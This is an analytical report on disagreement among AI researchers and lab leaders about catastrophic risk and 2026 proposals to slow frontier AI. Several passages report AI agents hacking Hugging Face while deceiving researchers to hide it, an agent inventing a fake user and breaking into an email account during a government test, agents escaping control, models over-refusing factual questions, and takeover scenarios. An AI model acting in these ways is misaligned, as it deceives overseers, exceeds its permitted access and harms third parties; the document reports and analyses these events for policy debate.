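LeCun has changed his mind much less. In June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He later left Meta and founded AMI Labs, a company in Paris. It is building world models for industry, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. These systems learn how their surroundings behave so that they can predict what will happen next.

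In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also said he had "zero concerns" about a recent series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their developers' control, though the headline applied that phrase to extinction. He called Dario Amodei of Anthropic "completely deluded". According to The Decoder, he had already called Amodei "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems" in a post while he was at Meta.

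At a press event in Seoul eleven days after the interview appeared, LeCun argued against slowing AI development, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated. It does not understand the physical world, and robots will need an entirely new kind of system. Developers can adjust language models not to give dangerous answers, he said, and because progress comes gradually in many areas, no AI with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule over people. He thinks developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

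He also attacks his opponents' motives. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, and that its followers in AI companies suffer from "paranoia". Critics could easily question either man's motives, since LeCun's company offers an alternative to the language models whose limits he stresses, and Bengio's laboratory raises money to prevent the catastrophe he predicts. But both men held their views before they founded these organizations, so the money probably does not explain their disagreement.

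### Other eminent researchers fit neither side

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in Bengio's second step. Like LeCun, he thinks large language models are a dead end, but his reason is that they imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He still expects machines to eventually become more intelligent than people and gain power as a result. In talks since 2023 he has argued that people should prepare for this succession and need not fear it. So better evidence that AI will escape human control might not persuade Sutton to support restraint.

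Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized deep learning for years, takes almost the opposite position. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he dismisses extinction by 2030 as a fantasy but says AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks. He thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse.

### Can present methods lead beyond human control?

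LeCun's exceptions for mathematics and software now cover a great deal. In 2026 a group of AI agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in about four days. AI has also contributed to discoveries in other fields. Ma reports that Anthropic's Claude helped find a new enzyme system with properties similar to CRISPR's, a discovery that is hard to describe as reproducing old knowledge.

Software also matters most to the fear that AI will speed up its own development. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its programs. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio 2026), a skeptical essay, describes a report by the evaluation group METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on standard tests had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to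 AI help with coding. It stressed that this was very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

An AI system can escape control on a computer network without understanding the physical world. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They had instructions to work out how to exploit a software flaw, but according to Ma they also cooperated with one another and deceived the researchers to hide what they had done.

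LeCun can fairly reply that breaking into a company is very different from overpowering humanity, which would require factories, electricity and probably robots. The events of 2026 have not refuted his view that language models will never be able to overpower humanity, but that view is less comforting than it was in 2023 because it no longer implies that these models will stay under control in the meantime. Researchers also have no reliable way to predict what comes next. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that they lack even clear frameworks for thinking about what is likely to happen once AI systems design their own successors. If so, neither LeCun's certainty nor confident predictions of doom have much support.

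His point about gradual progress has a simpler problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap G between what AI can do and what people's safeguards can handle:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap grows whenever capability rises faster than the safeguards, even if both rise smoothly. Suppose AI capability stands at 60 and the safeguards can handle 100. If capability rises by 20 points a year and the safeguards by 10, then after t years G = −40 + 10t. The safeguards are adequate for four years and inadequate after that, even though capability rises by the same amount every year. The paper notes that a growing gap does not prove that the safeguards will ever fail, since people may improve them faster once they see the margin shrinking. LeCun needs to show that they would do this in time, which gradual progress alone does not establish.

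### Can engineers make AI safe step by step?

LeCun said the agents in the July hack did what people had asked them to do, inside sandboxes (closed test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable". He has some support from people who worry more than he does. An OpenAI safety researcher also named weak cybersecurity as a main reason AI might do great harm.

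In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, some of which happened after the company added safeguards in response to the July attack. This counts against LeCun's view that bad sandboxes were the whole problem, since better ones should have fixed it. It isn't decisive, because the new safeguards may also have been poor. A fairer test would be whether companies with good security also have such incidents.

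The comparison with jets also fails in one respect, because a faulty engine does not behave differently when an inspector is present. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the same event as Hinton, described a British government test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public website for software. When the code's maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a second user to vouch for the request and broke into the maintainer's email. Engineers can learn from small failures only if they find out about them, and agents that hide their failures make that harder.

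Hinton's deeper objection is that step-by-step engineering assumes people survive their mistakes. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he said. LeCun answers that this situation will never arise, because systems will improve slowly enough for engineers to correct them along the way. Much of their disagreement about engineering therefore comes from how fast they expect AI to improve. Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which would leave little time for trial and error.

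### What does openness risk?

LeCun has long argued that companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers that record the strength of each connection, so that anyone can run and modify the models. He thinks this stops a few companies from controlling what people learn through AI and lets more people find flaws. In the post reported by The Decoder, he suggested that Amodei might believe "the unwashed masses are too stupid or immoral" to be given such a tool.

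Hinton opposes publishing the weights of the most capable models because anyone who has them can retrain a model for harmful uses at a small fraction of the original cost. This is a serious problem for LeCun's claim that developers can adjust models not to give dangerous answers, since anyone who downloads the weights can undo the adjustment. LeCun also defends unrestricted release, and his case would be stronger if he defended only one of these positions.

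Secrecy did not prevent the incidents of 2026, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which keeps its best models to itself. But OpenAI could shut its agents down, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Publishing weights therefore resembles publishing the number of neutrons per fission in 1939, because a single developer can decide for everyone and nobody can reverse the decision.

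### Is the wider field divided in the same way?

The latest survey suggests that more researchers lean toward Hinton and Bengio than toward LeCun on what to do about the risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In an earlier survey described by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 percent said that it should. These results do not prove that opinion shifted, because a person can oppose the fastest possible development without wanting to slow down.

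Experts also rate the danger of catastrophe quite high when the definition is broad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things continued as usual. A catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, so LeCun could accept a fair number of these estimates without expecting anything like extinction.

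The older 2023 survey asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question, the median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Half of the respondents gave 5 percent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27.4 percent (2 × 16.2 − 5). Many researchers were therefore close to LeCun's view, and a large minority were at least as worried as Hinton.

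Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way steers people toward taking it seriously. The organizers measured some effects of wording by giving differently worded questions to random groups of respondents. That does not fully answer the objection, because every version still asked people to put a number on something many had perhaps never considered.

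The results also depend heavily on who answers. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question. Researchers who feel strongly about extinction may likewise be more willing to fill in a survey about it.

In the surveys, researchers' opinions are spread widely between the two leaders' positions, not clustered in two camps as they might be if the founders' dispute had divided the field. Researchers' estimates also don't reliably predict what they will support. According to Tech Brew, those who thought AI would inevitably match human abilities were more likely to favor fast development.

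### What the disagreement does to restraint

Eminent scientists can take part in restraint even if they doubt the danger. Bohr and Fermi both went along with secrecy without first having to change their estimate of the risk.

The physicists' situation made restraint easier than LeCun's does. Szilard's circle asked only for a delay in printing certain papers. Fermi worked with the people who asked, and Pegram, who headed his department, had a say in the matter. LeCun works at a different company from the people who want to slow down, and on a different kind of system. Nobody has asked him to hold back a particular result, and he has no counterpart to Pegram. Supporters of slower development mostly want his endorsement, which is hard for him to give because he considers the danger imaginary.

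LeCun's refusal also does less direct damage than Joliot's did. Joliot had the result that mattered and published it. LeCun has left Meta, so he cannot speed up its language models, the kind of model that proposals to slow down mainly concern. This could change if world models turn out to be as important as he expects. An agreement would then need his laboratory's cooperation, and he has already rejected the reasons for it.

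For now the disagreement matters most outside the field. Politicians can choose which expert to quote, unlike followers in the averaging model of opinion, who end up halfway between two leaders with fixed and opposite views. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio endorsed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. LeCun opposed it, and the governor vetoed it that September. Companies and several members of Congress had also lobbied against the bill, so LeCun's part in its defeat may have been small. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took a position close to LeCun's when he said the Hugging Face attack was the responsibility of OpenAI's management.

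Hinton and Bengio agree about the danger but also want different responses to it. Hinton told The Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. He regards a slowdown by the companies as better than nothing but wants independent evaluators to test their models. Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton is also pleased that Anthropic warns about its own technology. Bengio says "We need to slow down" and asks researchers who put safety first to leave such companies. In October 2026 both men and about 400 other scientists signed a letter with a narrower request, for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures.

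Full agreement among the three founders would not be enough to slow AI down, and may not be necessary. In 1939 the scientists with the most standing were also doing the experiments. Today companies own the computers and the models, and none of the three founders runs a company that leads in language models. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* are closer to the work, and include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. But they asked the US government to help develop the means of slowing down, and did not promise to slow down themselves.

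Bengio tried to use what remained of the old network by addressing his letter to people he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He acknowledged that they had good reasons to stay at their companies, because employees see far more than the public does, have more resources to change things, and might leave a company less careful if the careful ones quit. Bengio also quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic a few weeks earlier and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who stayed. LeCun's argument that the danger was imaginary had not persuaded these colleagues, who feared it but kept working because they believed others would continue the race without them and that the best they could do was make their own part of it safe.

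## How the heads of the leading AI laboratories know one another

Unlike the founders of deep learning, the people who run the leading AI companies can decide how fast to train new models. Most of them have known one another for about a decade. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI in 2015, and Dario Amodei worked there before starting Anthropic. Musk now heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sutskever runs the smaller Safe Superintelligence, and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta.

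### OpenAI's origins in fear of DeepMind

Musk was an early investor in DeepMind and tried to keep Google from buying it in 2014. According to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), Google's co-founder Larry Page then agreed to a "safety council" that included Musk. The council, which Musk dismissed as "basically bullshit", met once, at SpaceX, with Hassabis present.

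In January 2015 Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Musk and Sutskever (then at Google) attended a meeting in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organizers kept out the press and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission, so that people would speak candidly.

Less than five months later, Altman proposed a new laboratory to Musk in a message included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that comes largely from court records. Altman thought that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". On the day OpenAI launched, he told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI large counteroffers the next day. OpenAI raised the salary of each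 member of its founding team by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore such offers. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

Musk feared Hassabis in particular. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, and Sutskever as saying that Musk worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Musk said in an interview reported by Fortune (2023) that hiring Sutskever was the key moment in the end of his friendship with Page.

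The Future of Life Institute held a second meeting in January 2017, at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The attendance list in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) includes Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg, Musk, Page and Sutskever, but not Zuckerberg. Musk and Hassabis sat on the same panel. The meeting produced 23 principles. One was that AI teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards" (quoted in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn, 2017), but there was no way to check compliance and no penalty for violations.

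These meetings are good evidence that the laboratory leaders knew one another, but not that they trusted one another. Musk had met Hassabis, invested in DeepMind and discussed safety with him, but still helped found a competitor because he feared what Hassabis might do.

### The departure that created Anthropic

Amodei's ties to OpenAI began in a shared house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco. According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, he lived there in 2016 with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy. Brockman often visited and argued that AI developers should tell all Americans what was coming, while Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Amodei joined OpenAI that summer.

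Musk left OpenAI in early 2018. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told the two men that they could fire him if he did a bad job. Like the go-betweens in Burt's work, Altman could promise each side something different until they talked to each other.

One dispute between Amodei and Altman was about a promise of restraint. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Amodei wanted to make sure Microsoft, which was about to invest $1 billion, could not veto a sale of OpenAI, because he thought a sale was the most likely way to keep that promise. Altman told him Microsoft had refused. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's summary of reporting by Kevin Roose of The Atlantic, lists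 this among the times Amodei believed Altman had misled him.

Amodei and six colleagues announced their departure in December 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. They had called the negotiations over their exit "The Divorce". According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), the two sides discussed how many employees Amodei could take, how long they would avoid poaching each other's staff, who could keep internal research and whether they could criticize each other in public.

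The hostility has lasted. In February 2026 the Indian prime minister asked a line of technology leaders to join hands on stage, and Altman and Amodei touched elbows instead. Soon afterward Altman announced a deal for classified work with the Pentagon while Anthropic was fighting with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to his staff. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI* quotes him saying in an interview that there was no point in arguing with people he did not trust.

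Much of this history comes from people who took a side, and each company gains customers and recruits if the other looks untrustworthy. But even if Altman misled nobody, Amodei's belief that he did would make an agreement between them harder to reach.

### Altman's removal and Musk's lawsuit

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Sutskever, a board member, had told three other members that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". The board had also found that Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the procedures for reviewing new models before release.

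Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board then approached Amodei about merging the two companies and replacing Altman. The idea did not get far. According to The New York Times (2023), the directors backed down after five days under pressure from large investors and from employees who threatened to leave with Altman. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats. Toner and McCauley had both been at Asilomar in 2017.

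The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, which is stronger than an informal sanction, and they still lost more than he did. Employees may have supported him out of loyalty, because they expected to sell shares soon, or for other reasons. The episode suggests that a punishment will fail if staff and investors think it will hurt them more than the offense did, though it doesn't prove that nobody can punish the head of a laboratory.

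Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. Ruwitch (2026) reported that he wanted both men removed and up to $150 billion paid by OpenAI and Microsoft to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In May 2026 a jury deliberated for about two hours and found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

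Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that many hours of testimony concerned Altman's integrity, but the case ended before the jury could consider whether anyone had broken a promise. For that reason, and because Musk ran a competitor by then, his lawsuit is weak evidence that Altman deceived him. It is better evidence that an understanding among founders is hard to enforce nine years later.

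### How many of the ties still work

A rough count shows how much these ruptures matter. Take Hassabis, Legg, Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sutskever and Zuckerberg, and count a tie if two of them worked at or governed the same laboratory, wrote a paper together, or if one invested in the other's company. At least 11 of the 21 possible ties have existed, a density of 0.52. These are the most informative:

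| Pair | What they shared | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Amodei | Work at OpenAI | Amodei left to found a rival |
| Altman and Musk | The founding of OpenAI | Musk sued |
| Altman and Sutskever | The founding of OpenAI | Sutskever helped to dismiss him |
| Musk and Hassabis | Musk's investment in DeepMind | Musk helped to found a rival |
| Hassabis and Legg | The founding of DeepMind | No public break |
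| Hassabis and Sutskever | A 2016 paper on a program that plays the board game Go | No public break |
| Legg and Amodei | A 2017 paper on training AI with human preferences | No public break |

Without Altman's three broken ties, the density falls to 0.38, and Altman, who heads one of the most important companies in the network, has no tie to any of the other six. A count that included private conversations might give a different result.

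Other relationships look better, including the one between Amodei and Hassabis. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out. By this count, Zuckerberg has no tie to the other heads. In 2016 he called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical", and his company has dealt with the other laboratories mostly by hiring their people. In 2025, for example, Meta made Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory.

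### Ties below the top

Researchers move between the companies often enough to keep them connected even when their leaders are not speaking. Jan Leike was at DeepMind when he attended the 2017 meeting, and later led safety work at OpenAI. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) describes his subsequent move to Anthropic. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI, also went to Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, worked with Amodei on language models at OpenAI.

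Friendship, marriage and investment also link the laboratories. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, sat on OpenAI's board and later joined Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for the 2015 and 2017 meetings and invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Google, which owns DeepMind, has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

The companies have some formal channels too. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about security flaws, threats and dangerous abilities in their models. Musk's company was not among these six.

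In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and each relaxed some safeguards to allow the testing. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company let its rival publish unflattering results, which took some trust. But they tested models already on sale, and a company that broke a promise to slow down would probably do so with an unreleased one.

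In the same period Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its Claude models, saying OpenAI's staff had broken the terms of use. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. This is a rare case of one laboratory penalizing another, and it did OpenAI little harm, since OpenAI had its own models.

### Who would learn of a broken promise

News travels between the laboratories. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), when OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. A rumor that a rival had broken an agreement might also make a company speed up.

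Employees would probably notice a breach first, but they may know only part of what their company is doing. While at OpenAI, Amodei made much of his team's code and many of its message channels private because he thought some research was hazardous to share, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information. Such secrecy helps contain dangerous results, but it also makes a breach harder for colleagues to notice.

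Employees who do notice have reasons to stay quiet, including confidentiality agreements and shares that may be worth a lot of money. Until 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take back the shares of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticize it. Some people speak anyway. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, accused AI companies of racing toward self-improving AI when he resigned from Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His warning was about the companies' general direction, which was already public. Someone revealing a secret training run would take a greater legal risk.

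Among lab heads, as among scientists who gossip about one another, being caught breaking an agreement on restraint matters less when there is little goodwill left to lose. Altman and Amodei have little, so neither can credibly threaten to stop sharing drafts with the other or inviting him to dinner.

The leaders could still lose staff, customers and the trust of governments. Anthropic's experience in November 2026 gives some idea of how much critics can hurt a company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 people, including Coxon, protesting outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. It also describes prominent safety researchers, once allies, who now saw the company as a threat. Anthropic still ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion, and although its value later fell toward $1 trillion, AI shares had been under pressure for other reasons.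 Losing researchers would hurt more, because a company cannot easily replace the few people who know how to train its best models.

### Whether a chief executive can bind a company

A professor who agrees to stop an experiment can usually make the laboratory stop, but a chief executive has to satisfy directors, investors and business partners, and may lose the job before the promise expires. Competition law also limits what rival companies may agree to, a problem that Szilard and Berg did not face.

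Some chief executives have more freedom than others. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. According to TechYes's description of a trial exhibit, Musk wrote in 2015 that he could "pretty much do what I want" at SpaceX because it was private. Hassabis is a highly respected scientist with a Nobel Prize, but he heads one part of a much larger company, and any promise of restraint he made would need the support of Google's management.

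Amodei has sometimes resisted investors. At OpenAI, his team's fear that GPT-3 might be AGI delayed Microsoft's investment for months. An investor in Anthropic told The Information that Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. But competition weakened his company's commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. According to Frontier Voices, Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

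OpenAI's staff and investors forced the board to reinstate Altman in 2023, when the company was growing quickly under him. They might not support him if he asked them to give up revenue, and he could not count on staff to threaten mass resignation again to protect a slowdown. His return therefore does not show that he could commit OpenAI to one.

### The laboratories outside the circle

The heads of the Chinese laboratories have much weaker personal ties to this group. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of Baidu, was on the 2017 program at Asilomar, but he was based in California and left the company soon afterward. According to Z Finance, Amodei once refused to visit China because he feared being kidnapped. When four American laboratory heads endorsed slower development in September 2026, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that nothing similar was happening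 in China.

There are more ties among researchers. Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese company Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote papers with Google researchers. Tencent hired a chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, from OpenAI in 2025. These researchers know many of the same people as staff at the American laboratories, which might help warnings pass between the two countries. But they work under a different government, and an American company could do little if they broke a promise.

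Zhipu, another Chinese developer, signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Since 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have also met Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, a fellow Turing Award winner, to discuss limits that no AI system should cross. These scientists can talk more freely than executives, but they do not control the companies' computers.

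## What the AI laboratories said and did about slowing down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that it would probably slow or pause its work if other leading developers did too and if everyone could verify it. Such a promise doesn't commit a company to anything until its rivals act. Over the next six months most of the industry's leaders agreed publicly that AI development should slow down, but each still had a reason to wait for the others.

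### The July statement and three plans for regulation

Employees of the frontier laboratories described the same difficulty in July, in *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort concerning AI research that AI itself carries out. The list of signers has since grown to 1,386 and includes the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, as well as Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei.

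John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". A researcher at OpenAI may want a slower pace and suspect that people at Google do too, but can't rely on this until they have all said so publicly. In the six-person network, Clara held back a result only if she thought it likely enough that all her colleagues would. A public list can be an easy way to raise such estimates. But the signers who commented did so in a personal capacity, so the list is better evidence of what employees want than of what their companies will do.

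*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares plans that three company heads, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Amodei, published within five weeks of one another. All three wanted independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release. They also wanted a single body, led by the United States, to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They differed over how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release.

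Under such a plan, the three men would not have to trust one another, because the regulator would check them all. This may be why Altman and Amodei could agree on it despite their history. But governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

### Amodei's essay and its endorsements

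Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

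Amodei thought that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently or deceive people well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and wrote that they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment.

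The plan had three steps, with different conditions attached:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now".
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging, and will require government support".
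3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic therefore promised to take only one step on its own, which would let outsiders watch it. Any limit on the speed of development came in the later steps, which depended on rivals and governments.

Amodei also argued that American companies could not slow down by more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. If the lead is 8 months and the Americans cut their speed by a quarter while the Chinese keep going as before, the lead lasts 32 months, but the slowdown gains only 8 months in total. A smaller cut would make the lead last longer without increasing the total time gained. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for therefore requires a lead at least that long, or Chinese cooperation.

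Amodei suggested restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which could preserve the lead over China but might also make its government less willing to cooperate. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a range of possible international agreements. Amodei thought the easiest would be a ban on narrow uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other.

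Berkowitz reports that three rival leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours. An hour after publication, Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Ninety minutes later, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed.

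Altman went somewhat further than Musk and Hassabis. He promised outside evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI and said that the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. But none of these endorsements included a speed, a starting date or a condition under which a company would stop training, so it was hard to say what would count as breaking them.

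### Who objected, and why

Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes him as more optimistic about AI's future and reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay appeared.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to get rules that suit them. He and others also argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. The dare was fair, since no law prevents a company from delaying its own models. A company that slowed down alone would show that it meant what it said, but carrying on would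 not prove that it was insincere, because it may simply believe that its rivals won't stop.

Other critics suspected Amodei's motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the essay made a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked why anyone should let the industry police itself.

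If every company slows by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead and spends less to do so, whereas a limit on only the most advanced models lets the others catch up. Musk's company had more to gain from the second kind of slowdown. Musk also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Amodei, because Anthropic was a major customer for his data centers.

The companies needed help from a government whose president had little sympathy for their warnings. Two days after the essay, Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November, he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

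According to Parekh, neither Washington nor Beijing took up Amodei's proposal. That month the White House did announce a smaller step, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an emergency, but it would not show either one how fast the other was training models.

### Why rival companies cannot simply agree

American competition law was a further obstacle, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had explained before the September essay. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification. These include agreements to limit output, because they usually serve to raise prices. A joint pause looks much the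 same in form, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. He considers three versions:

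| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with which each company has a separate contract | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still halts another's work |
| Formal agreement | The companies, which bind themselves to one another | High, because a court may treat it as a plain limit on output |

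Companies face more legal risk the more binding their agreement is. They could trust a pause more if each had to notify the others, submit to checks and pay a penalty for cheating, but each of these provisions would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

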